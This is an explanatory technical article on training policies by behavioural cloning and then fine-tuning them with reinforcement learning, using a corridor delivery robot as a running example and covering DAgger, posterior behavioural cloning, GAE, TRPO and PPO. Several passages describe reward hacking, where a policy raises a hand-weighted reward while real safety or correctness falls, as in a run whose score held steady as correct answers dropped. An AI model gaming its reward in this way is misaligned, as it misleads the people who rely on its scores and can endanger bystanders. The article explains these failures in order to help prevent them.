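# Fine-tuning imitation-trained policies with reinforcement learning, and how hand-weighted safety rewards get hacked

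## The two training stages and the problem of the written reward

Engineers often train a neural network to act in two stages. The network first copies recorded examples of someone doing a task well, such as driving a car, gripping a tool or answering a question. Then it acts for itself, a scoring rule grades the results, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Copying gives basic competence quickly, and reinforcement can take the network past the people it copied. But reinforcement improves whatever the scoring rule measures. When designers want safe behaviour, they often write the rule as a sum of several measurements, with weights chosen by judgement, and a network can raise that sum without becoming any safer.

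### States, actions and return

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot must travel the length of a 20-metre corridor that it shares with people, some of whom step out of doorways without looking. Operators have driven it down the corridor many times by remote control (teleoperation), and its computer has logged the sensor readings alongside the operators' commands. The designers first use these logs to train the robot to imitate the operators, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning.

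The *state* is the information the robot has at a given moment: distances to nearby objects, its own speed, and how much corridor is left. (Textbooks call the robot's partial view an observation, to separate it from the true state of the world, but much applied work ignores the distinction.) Ten times a second the robot issues an *action*, here a speed and a turning rate. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action in each state. The policy uses probabilities because reinforcement learning needs some variation in behaviour to compare.

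An *episode* is one complete run. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an episode as starting in a state set by the environment. The policy picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, repeating this for a fixed number of steps before everything resets. The robot's episodes end early if it reaches the far end or hits something.

A *reward* is the number that follows an action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less: a *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Chance enters as well, since people move differently on each run and the policy draws its actions at random. So the second stage aims at the return averaged over many episodes. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with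 Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, write this expected return of a policy π as

$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. After an episode ends, the remaining rewards are simply zero.

Even this simple formula contains choices that affect safety. At one metre per second, the corridor takes 20 seconds, or 200 actions. With γ = 0.99, a penalty for a collision at the far end counts only about 0.13 as much at the start of the run as the same penalty incurred immediately. With γ = 0.999, it counts 0.82 as much. Averaging over runs can also hide rare accidents. If one policy collects a return of 10 on every run, and another collects 11 on ninety-nine runs and −89 on the hundredth, when it knocks somebody over, both have an expected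 return of 10.

### Two kinds of feedback

A learning system needs a signal of how well it is doing, and a person usually has to supply it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. An expert can judge the agent's behaviour with positive and negative rewards, or can demonstrate the task, and the signal is then the gap between the agent's behaviour and the demonstration.

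*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest use of demonstrations. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the action the operator took in each logged state. The result is a *cloned policy*. People who work on language models call this supervised fine-tuning; there the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Select and Improve* (2026) gives both training objectives for language models. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the summed log-probability of the responses in a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of responses that the model generates itself.

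Cloning learns from every recorded action, so the signal is dense and training tends to be stable and need little compute. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that cloning takes no account of task performance, and they conclude that pure imitation cannot exceed the demonstrator. That is perhaps a little strong, since averaging over several operators may cancel out their individual slips. Still, the objective does not train the policy to do better than the logs. Cloning treats a run in which the operator brushed past someone's elbow as just as good an example as a run that left a metre of space. A cloned policy's small mistakes also lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it tends to make further mistakes.

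Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts without showing it what to do. It can find behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but only if some attempts score better than others. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) describes a first run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. A later model, meant to search for information, similarly failed every format check because its queries were malformed. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples got learning started without any change to the reward function. Trial and error also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to produce a whole attempt before anything can grade it.

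Rajeswaran and colleagues ran the experiment that shows both weaknesses most clearly. They simulated a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements) and gave it four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, turning a pen, unlatching a door and hammering in a nail. With no demonstrations and a reward only for completing the task, the hand never succeeded at three of the four, so it learned nothing on those tasks. Cloning 25 demonstrations per task was usually not enough either. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. When the researchers cloned first and then applied reinforcement learning, with a gradually fading pull towards the demonstrations, the hand reached 90% success at hammering after the equivalent of about 6 hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning alone took about 50 hours, and succeeded only because the researchers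 had hand-written extra rewards for intermediate steps, a practice known as *reward shaping*. On the ball task, the combined method took 5.8 hours and reinforcement learning alone took 98.

The second stage also has limits. At the scale of those experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable at things it could already do. Verma measured a rise of about two points in first-attempt accuracy and a fall of about three points in the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

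### From Go to language models

AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, is the best-known early case. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human move in 57.0% of held-out positions. A second network started from the same weights and played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the game ended. It won more than 80% of its games against the first network. Silver and colleagues intended this stage to move the policy towards the correct goal of winning, rather than predictive accuracy. Yet inside the full program, which searches many moves ahead, the first network was the better source of candidate moves. They suggest this is because people consider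 a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The robot-hand experiments followed in 2017 with a method called demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), which *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) took from simulation to real hardware.

InstructGPT extended the sequence to general instruction-following. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on them. The contractors also ranked outputs from the models, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Finally, they fine-tuned the supervised model to increase its score from the reward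 model, using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that removes the incentive to change the policy too far in one update. Each episode consisted of one prompt and one response. A penalty based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, discouraged the model from drifting away from its supervised starting point. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

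Wagenmaker and colleagues call this order standard practice "from robotics to language". Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, call it a dominant paradigm for robots in the real world, where the second stage improves precision, throughput and robustness. For language models, the second stage has grown into a series of stages. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document an Amazon recipe with one supervised stage on nine million examples, followed by seven more stages, mostly reinforcement learning. They insist that the supervised stage has to provide answer formats that a checking program can read, and enough breadth that later rewards refine skills the model already has. The gains afterwards were uneven. The first reinforcement learning stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 68.2 to 73.5, but lowered the score on the 2025 AIME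 mathematics competition from 90.8 to 88.0.

There are exceptions. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned without any human games and became stronger than every earlier version. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model, R1-Zero, that skipped supervised fine-tuning and improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% through reinforcement learning. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek put supervised stages back in, both before the first round of reinforcement learning and between rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the reverse order for three of its models, with supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

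These cases are weak evidence against training a robot by cloning first. R1-Zero began from a model already trained to predict enormous amounts of human text, and Wagenmaker and colleagues regard that training as behavioural cloning. AlphaGo Zero did start without human examples, but in a game a program can determine exactly who won, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. A robot in a corridor full of people has neither advantage.

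### What the reward leaves out

The rules of Go settle who has won. For the delivery robot somebody has to write the reward, and a common form is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each $r_i$ is a *reward term*, one measured component such as progress along the corridor or contact with an obstacle. Each $w_i$ is a weight, and a reward whose weights were set by a person is a *hand-weighted reward*. The weights determine how many metres of progress make up for one bump. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning problems is about the smallest real example. It adds a term for the correct answer to a term for the required format, with equal weight. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a term for the share of words in the target language and accepted slightly worse performance.

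The robot's designers want something like a reasonably quick trip that leaves nobody hurt or frightened. This is the *true objective*. The written reward includes only what the robot can measure and the designers thought to include. A bumper detects contact, for example, but not a man flattening himself against the wall to let the robot through. The designers also guessed the weights, with ordinary trips in mind. On ordinary trips, like those the operators drove, the written reward and the true objective rise and fall together closely enough that nobody notices a mismatch. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that no operator ever showed, and the highest scores may occur where the two disagree. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score goes up while the true objective suffers.

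A training dashboard may show nothing wrong while the written reward diverges from what the designers want. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Designers can also create such a gap knowingly. During InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness even when a user might be asking for something harmful, because the alternative required difficult design decisions that they left to later work. In the final evaluation, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

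Some developers now design training to limit reward hacking. Chang and colleagues order their stages largely by how easily a policy could game each reward. Programmatic checks of mathematics and code come early and a judge of open-ended quality comes last, so that the most gameable reward is used for the shortest time. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning problems. In R1's final round of reinforcement learning, it used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more training on that reward could lead to hacking.

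## Training the starting policy from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning treats the operators' logs as an ordinary prediction problem. Its training loss is the average *negative log-likelihood* of the recorded actions,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and M for the number of recorded state–action pairs. If the policy gave the operator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the pair adds 4.6.

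Speeds and turning rates are continuous, so the network often outputs a single action $\mu_\theta(s)$ instead, and training minimises the squared error $\|a - \mu_\theta(s)\|^2$. This is a special case of the same loss. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on $\mu_\theta(s)$, its negative log-likelihood is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. However, minimising squared error averages the demonstrated actions. If half the operators pass a parked trolley on the left and half on the right, the average action goes straight into the trolley. Diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action, can represent both routes and are now common in robotics.

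Santana sets out the procedure, which is the same for either loss:

1. Cut the recorded runs into separate state–action pairs and shuffle them.
2. Take a small batch and compute the policy's output for each state.
3. Average the loss over the batch and compute its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest.
4. Move the weights a small step the opposite way.
5. Continue through all the pairs, then reshuffle and start again. One full pass is an *epoch*.

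Shuffling treats the pairs as independent, but when the robot drives itself, each action helps to determine the next state.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can matter. Suppose that the policy picks a different action from the operator with probability e per step, measured in states that the operator visits. Let J be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

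$$J(\text{cloned policy}) \le J(\text{operator}) + eT^2$$

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that both grow with T. The chance of at least one mistake during the run is at most eT, and a mistake that takes the robot into situations the demonstrations didn't cover can spoil the rest of the run, up to T steps.

If the delivery robot returned to familiar states after each mistake, e = 0.001 would mean an average of 0.2 mistakes per 200-step run. The bound allows an extra cost of 40. If the first mistake spoils every later step, the robot averages about 19 bad steps per run, or about 71 in a corridor twice as long. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, because on some problems the cost grows with the square of T.

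Their remedy is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation). The designers clone a policy from the logs and let it drive. The operator then labels each state the robot reached, including those it reached by mistake, with the action he would have taken. The designers add these pairs to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

The extra cost is then at most about uTe, plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. If the robot drifts towards a wall and the operator can correct it at a cost of 5, uTe is 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1. But when a mistake cannot be undone, such as knocking someone over, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than cloning's. Also, e now measures the error over all the states visited in training, including the awkward ones, so it will probably be higher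 than it was on the tidy logs.

DAgger also requires running a partly trained policy on the robot and having a person label ten states for every second of driving. It is much more attractive when the expert is a program. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) used DAgger to merge separate trotting, crawling and hurdling policies for a four-legged robot into one, with the separate policies supplying the labels.

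Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning with the log-likelihood loss can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth without any interaction. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, that the network can represent the expert, and that one network serves for every step. Under these conditions, enough demonstrated runs limit the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and a departure adds at most T to the policy's gap to the expert. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen this gap once rewards were scaled for length. The corridor logs break the first assumption because they come from several operators with different habits. For such experts, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, but growth can still be linear if mistakes are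 recoverable.

The worst case is more severe with continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed that the error of a smooth, deterministic cloned policy can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even where disturbances die out by themselves. A policy almost never reproduces a continuous command exactly, and its own corrections can amplify the error. In a simulation of their hard case, a policy that sent no commands ended up closer to the expert than any of the learned policies. That system was built to be difficult, and the result does not mean that ordinary robots behave this way.

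Some precautions take less effort than DAgger. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) analyses two that robot engineers already used. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before using a new observation. This prevents errors from growing exponentially if the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. In the corridor, though, a robot carrying out a chunk of five actions would go half a second without reacting to anyone who steps out.

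The other precaution is to add small random errors to the motor commands during some demonstrations, while logging the commands the operator actually gave. The operator has to keep correcting the robot, so the logs include examples of recovering from errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving some runs undisturbed, because the disturbed ones drift away from normal driving. On a simulated running robot, adding errors did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds.

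Liu and colleagues made eight noisy copies of every logged state and paired each with the original action. The copies train the network on a wider range of inputs but, as they point out, provide no recovery actions. For example, a copy that places the robot 10 centimetres nearer the wall is still labelled "straight on", even though an operator would have steered away.

### What reinforcement learning needs from the cloned policy

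A policy can imitate well and still be a poor place to start reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce actions that the policy sometimes takes. Wagenmaker and colleagues express this as *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy π has coverage κ if, for every state and action,

$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \kappa \, \pi^{\beta}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^{\beta}$ is the demonstrator's policy and κ is greater than zero. The policy may then need 1/κ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a given action. With κ = 0.01, something that the operators do on one visit in ten might turn up once in a thousand.

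A cloned policy can leave out actions that the demonstrators took only rarely. Suppose operators brake hard for a half-open door one time in fifty, and the logs contain twenty such doors. The chance that nobody brakes hard for any of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. A policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies will then never brake hard for a half-open door, so reinforcement learning cannot find out whether braking helps, however often the policy is run. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that with too few demonstrations there are problems where, at least half the time, no policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator.

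A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be practically zero. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared the actions sampled from one cloned policy with those from three policies trained separately on the same data. The single policy's actions clustered tightly and were much less spread out than the combined actions of the three. So at least some of the narrowness came from the individual training run, not from the demonstrator's consistency.

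The obvious fix, making the policy act at random a small fraction of the time, adds as much noise where the right action is clear as where it is doubtful. A random swerve does little harm in an empty corridor but could be disastrous next to a pram. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, in the worst case, to keep the policy's return within ε of the demonstrator's return, the random fraction can be at most on the order of ε, which limits the coverage to the order of ε divided by the number of actions.

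### Posterior Behavioral Cloning

Their alternative adds randomness only where the demonstrations leave doubt. It starts by treating every possible demonstrator policy as equally likely, updates on the logs, and averages over the policies that remain plausible. With A possible actions, and a state that appears in the logs n(s) times, this *posterior* policy gives action a the probability

$$\frac{n(s,a) + 1}{n(s) + A}$$

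where n(s,a) counts how often the demonstrator took that action there. With five actions and three visits, an action that nobody took gets 1/8. After 300 visits it gets 1/305. The full method mixes a small share of this policy into the cloned one. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and achieves coverage of roughly 1/(A + T) for the demonstrator's rarer actions. No method with that performance guarantee can do much better than 1/A.

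Real robots never visit exactly the same state twice, so the practical version can't rely on counts. Instead, it trains a group of simple predictors, each on a random resample of the demonstrations, and measures how much their predictions disagree in each state. It then clones the demonstrations as usual, but adds random noise to each action in proportion to the disagreement. The procedure is all supervised learning and uses no reward.

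Wagenmaker and colleagues tested it on three tasks in the Robomimic simulator and sixteen kitchen tasks in the Libero simulator. They compared it with plain cloning and with cloning on actions with the same amount of noise everywhere. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after applying one improvement method, *best-of-N sampling*. Best-of-N sampling runs the policy 2,000 times and trains a value network on the successes and failures. It then draws several actions at each step and executes the one with the highest predicted value.

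| Task | Plain cloning | Uniform noise | Posterior Behavioral Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

The policies start out about equally good, which is the aim of the method. The gain afterwards is large on Libero and within the margin of error on Square. However, when the researchers fine-tuned with a version of PPO for diffusion policies, the new method helped substantially on Square, reaching 75% success with about half as many samples as plain cloning.

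On a real WidowX robot arm, the researchers cloned ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then ran best-of-N with 100 attempts per task. On the corn task, plain cloning improved from 3 successes in 20 to 5, and the new method from 7 to 13. On picking up a banana, which nobody had demonstrated, plain cloning improved from 2 to 10 and the new method from 4 to 16. With twenty trials each, the difference in starting scores could easily be luck. The gap between 5 and 13 is harder to attribute to luck, although the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the best.

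One of their follow-up experiments shows that the best-of-N benefit on Lift came from having better actions to choose between after practice, not from more informative exploration. The experiment used one policy to gather the 2,000 practice runs and another to propose actions afterwards. Using plain cloning for practice and the new policy for proposals gave 82.7%, as good as using the new policy for both, while the reverse combination gave 29.4%. The PPO result is more relevant to a designer who plans to change the policy's weights.

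Hong and colleagues object that drawing new noise at each step makes a robot dither, with one random movement undoing the last. They instead add noise to the policy's inputs during cloning. This makes similar situations hard to tell apart, so the policy uses whole, coherent movements from neighbouring ones. During reinforcement learning, a second policy sets how much noise to add at each moment. In their experiments, this method covered more useful actions than Posterior Behavioral Cloning did, and it fine-tuned policies for real manipulation tasks in under an hour.

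### How much to demonstrate, and when to stop

The advantage of Posterior Behavioral Cloning depends on scarce data. Wagenmaker and colleagues deliberately kept many of their datasets small, with 5 demonstrations for Lift and 30 for Square in the PPO experiments. When they varied the number for Square, using another fine-tuning method, plain cloning matched it at 50 demonstrations, though 50 is not a general target. For safety, the number of runs matters less than the number of dangerous moments in them. A thousand trips down the corridor may include only a handful of people stepping out of doorways, so it makes sense to stage and record many of those encounters. Coverage is also relative to what the demonstrators do, so if no operator would ever make an emergency stop, a policy can have perfect coverage and never try one.

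How long to train on the demonstrations is less settled, and most of the evidence comes from language models. Verma ends this stage when the loss and the share of correctly predicted tokens level off. In one healthy run, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests one to three epochs are usually enough for instruction-following.

Cloning for longer can do harm that doesn't show in the imitation score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that extra epochs often kept improving a model's score after cloning while reducing how much reinforcement learning could then improve it. In one set of mathematics experiments, the score after cloning explained only 43% of the variation in the final result. *SignalReasoner* (2026) found that, for a small model trained on signal-processing problems, starting reinforcement learning from the last cloning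 checkpoint led to noticeably lower final accuracy than starting from an earlier one. It attributes this to a loss of *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability across possible outputs.

Stopping too early is also a mistake. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints and found that the benefit rose sharply once the cloning loss had fallen to about 0.16. In that experiment, fitting the demonstrations more closely did not make the model less adaptable afterwards. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that long training tends to help models that will be used as they are, while early checkpoints can be better for models going on to reinforcement learning. Nobody can yet tell from the loss curve when to stop, so the safest course is to save several checkpoints, try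 a short round of reinforcement learning from each, and keep the one that does best afterwards. Measuring how often each checkpoint succeeds at least once in, say, 64 attempts is a check that takes less compute.

A squared-error cloning loss trains only the centre of the action distribution, so the designer has to choose the width. It should be wide enough that the policy doesn't just repeat itself, but narrow enough to keep the skill it learned from cloning. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that their noise usually worked well at its calculated size, and that scaling it up too far lowered success both before and after fine-tuning. If the delivery robot's policy varies enough to discover hard braking, it will sometimes accelerate at the wrong moment too, so the robot should experiment in simulation or around padded dummies rather than around people in the corridor.

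## The clipped update and why it keeps training stable

A cloned policy that varies a little from run to run will do better on some runs than on others. Reinforcement learning uses those differences to change the network's weights. PPO does this by modifying an older method, the *policy gradient*, which gives a good direction for one small step but doesn't indicate how far to go.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

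Cloning raises the log-probability of every action in the operators' logs. A policy gradient method does the same for the policy's own actions, but multiplies each log-probability by a measure of how well the run went.

To derive it, write the expected return η as a sum over all possible episodes, each contributing its probability times its return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The log-probability of an episode is itself a sum, with one term for each action and one for each response of the environment. The environment's terms don't depend on the network's weights θ, so they drop out, and the designers never need an equation for how people step out of doorways. This leaves

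$$\nabla_\theta \eta = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\Psi_t$ (psi) is the return of the whole episode.

In this form the estimate is very noisy. An action can't change the rewards that came before it, so $\Psi_t$ needs to include only the later ones. We can also subtract any number that depends only on the state without changing the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to one. Suppose the robot's runs all score between 9 and 11. The raw scores increase the probability of every action it took, and only the small differences between the increases are informative. Subtracting 10 leaves weights between −1 and +1, which separate the better actions from the worse ones.

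The best simple choice is the advantage,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where V(s) is the return the policy can expect from state s, and Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a there first. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that this gives almost the lowest possible variance. An action better than the policy's average becomes more likely, and a worse one less likely.

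### Estimating the advantage

Nobody knows the true Q and V, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage compares two successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 8 as the robot approaches a half-open door. The robot keeps its speed and earns 0.1 for progress, but then someone steps out and the prediction falls to 5. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.1 + 4.95 − 8 = −2.95, so training makes the robot less likely to keep its speed in that state.

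This estimate contains only one real reward, so it has little noise, but the critic's errors go straight into it. The opposite approach is to add up all the rewards that actually followed and subtract V(s_t). A poor critic can't bias that estimate, but it includes the luck of everything else that happened on the run. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) takes a weighted average of the estimates that use one real reward, two, three and so on, with each weight λ times the one before. The average simplifies to

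$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the single δ, and λ = 1 gives the full return minus the critic's prediction. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They found that the best λ was well below the best γ. If the goal is to maximize the undiscounted total, a γ below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, while a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong.

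When accidents are rare, learning which earlier actions caused them depends heavily on the critic. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each step of delay multiplies a δ by 0.94. If the robot speeds up and hits someone two seconds later, the advantage of speeding up includes only 29% of the drop at the moment of impact. If the collision comes five seconds later, it includes 5%. The rest of the penalty reaches the earlier action only if the critic's prediction had already fallen before the impact, as the robot drove too fast past the doors. A critic trained on very few collisions may not have learned to lower its prediction there.

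### Using one batch for several steps

A batch of experience takes thousands of simulated steps to collect, but the plain policy gradient uses it for only one update, because the formula holds only for data from the current policy and the update changes that policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and reported that taking many optimization steps on the same batch often led to destructively large policy changes.

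The *probability ratio* corrects for part of the mismatch:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the batch. If it braked with probability 0.10 in some state and the updated policy would brake with probability 0.15, braking in that state is underrepresented in the batch by a factor of 1.5. Weighting each of those braking examples by 1.5 corrects for this. Training then maximises the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, known as the *surrogate objective*. Before the first step, every ratio is 1 and the surrogate objective's gradient is exactly the policy gradient.

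The ratio corrects for changes in which actions the policy chooses, but not for changes in which states it reaches. A robot that brakes more often will reach different states, such as standing still in front of a doorway with someone behind it, and the old batch has no examples of those. The surrogate objective is therefore reliable only near the old policy.

Supervised learning can usually recover from an oversized step, because the next batch still comes from the operators' logs and pulls the cloned policy back. In reinforcement learning, the spoiled policy collects the next batch. If a step leaves the robot veering into the wall two seconds after it sets off, the new data cover only the first two metres of corridor, and the advantages mostly compare one way of hitting the wall with another. The policy may never again reach the doorways, where it most needs practice. In CaRL, a driving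 project discussed in a later section, a higher learning rate with 959 off-policy steps (updates on data from an older policy) cut the driving score from 22 to 2.

### TRPO's limit on each update

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far the surrogate objective can be trusted. They proved that

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$$

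where L is the return that the surrogate predicts, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. An update that raises the whole right-hand side is certain to raise the true expected return.

The guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99, the fraction is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, so a divergence of 0.01 in the worst state would subtract 396 times the largest advantage. TRPO replaces this penalty with a constraint. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the states in the batch, below a chosen limit. This allows useful steps, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

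Solving the constrained problem requires a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and an iterative solver at every update. Schulman and colleagues also objected that TRPO doesn't work with dropout, a common form of training noise, or with a policy and critic that share layers. A KL penalty would be simpler, but they found no single weight that suited different problems, or even different phases of one problem.

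### PPO's clipped objective

PPO keeps ordinary gradient steps and changes the objective instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows examples for an action with an advantage of +2 and one with −2.

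| Advantage | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | Score (the smaller) | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Still pulled up |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Still pulled down |

When a good action has already become 1.5 times as likely, raising its probability further leaves the score at 2.4, so the gradient from that sample is zero. The gradient is also zero for a bad action whose probability has halved, because the score stays at −1.6. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action half as likely or a bad one 1.5 times as likely. This can happen because all samples share the same network weights, so an update that helps in one state can do harm in another. In these rows the minimum is the unclipped score,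 which still has a nonzero gradient, so training can correct the mistake.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) condenses all four cases into one rule. A sample contributes to the gradient if

$$\hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) \le 0 \quad \text{or} \quad |\rho_t - 1| \le \varepsilon$$

GRPO, a relative of PPO that a later section covers, computes the advantage differently but clips in the same way.

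The minimum is essential. Without it, a good action at a ratio of 0.5 would score a constant 1.6, so the update would not push its probability back up. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained a version of PPO that clipped without taking the minimum, and it failed on all of their simulated robot tasks.

Training alternates between collecting data and updating:

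1. Run the policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the simulator, and record the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
2. Use the critic to estimate the advantage of each recorded action.
3. Shuffle the steps into small batches and take a gradient step on each, updating the critic too. Repeat for several epochs.
4. Throw the data away and start again with the updated policy.

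When the policy and the critic share layers, the loss combines the clipped objective with the critic's squared error. Designers can also add a small entropy bonus so the policy keeps trying different actions.

Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. The best fixed-weight KL penalty scored 0.72, and the best self-adjusting one scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did much worse than random. With only three runs per task, the gaps between the clipping settings are not very informative, but the failure without any limit is clear. On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, although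 ACER, an older and more complicated method, had the better final score on 28.

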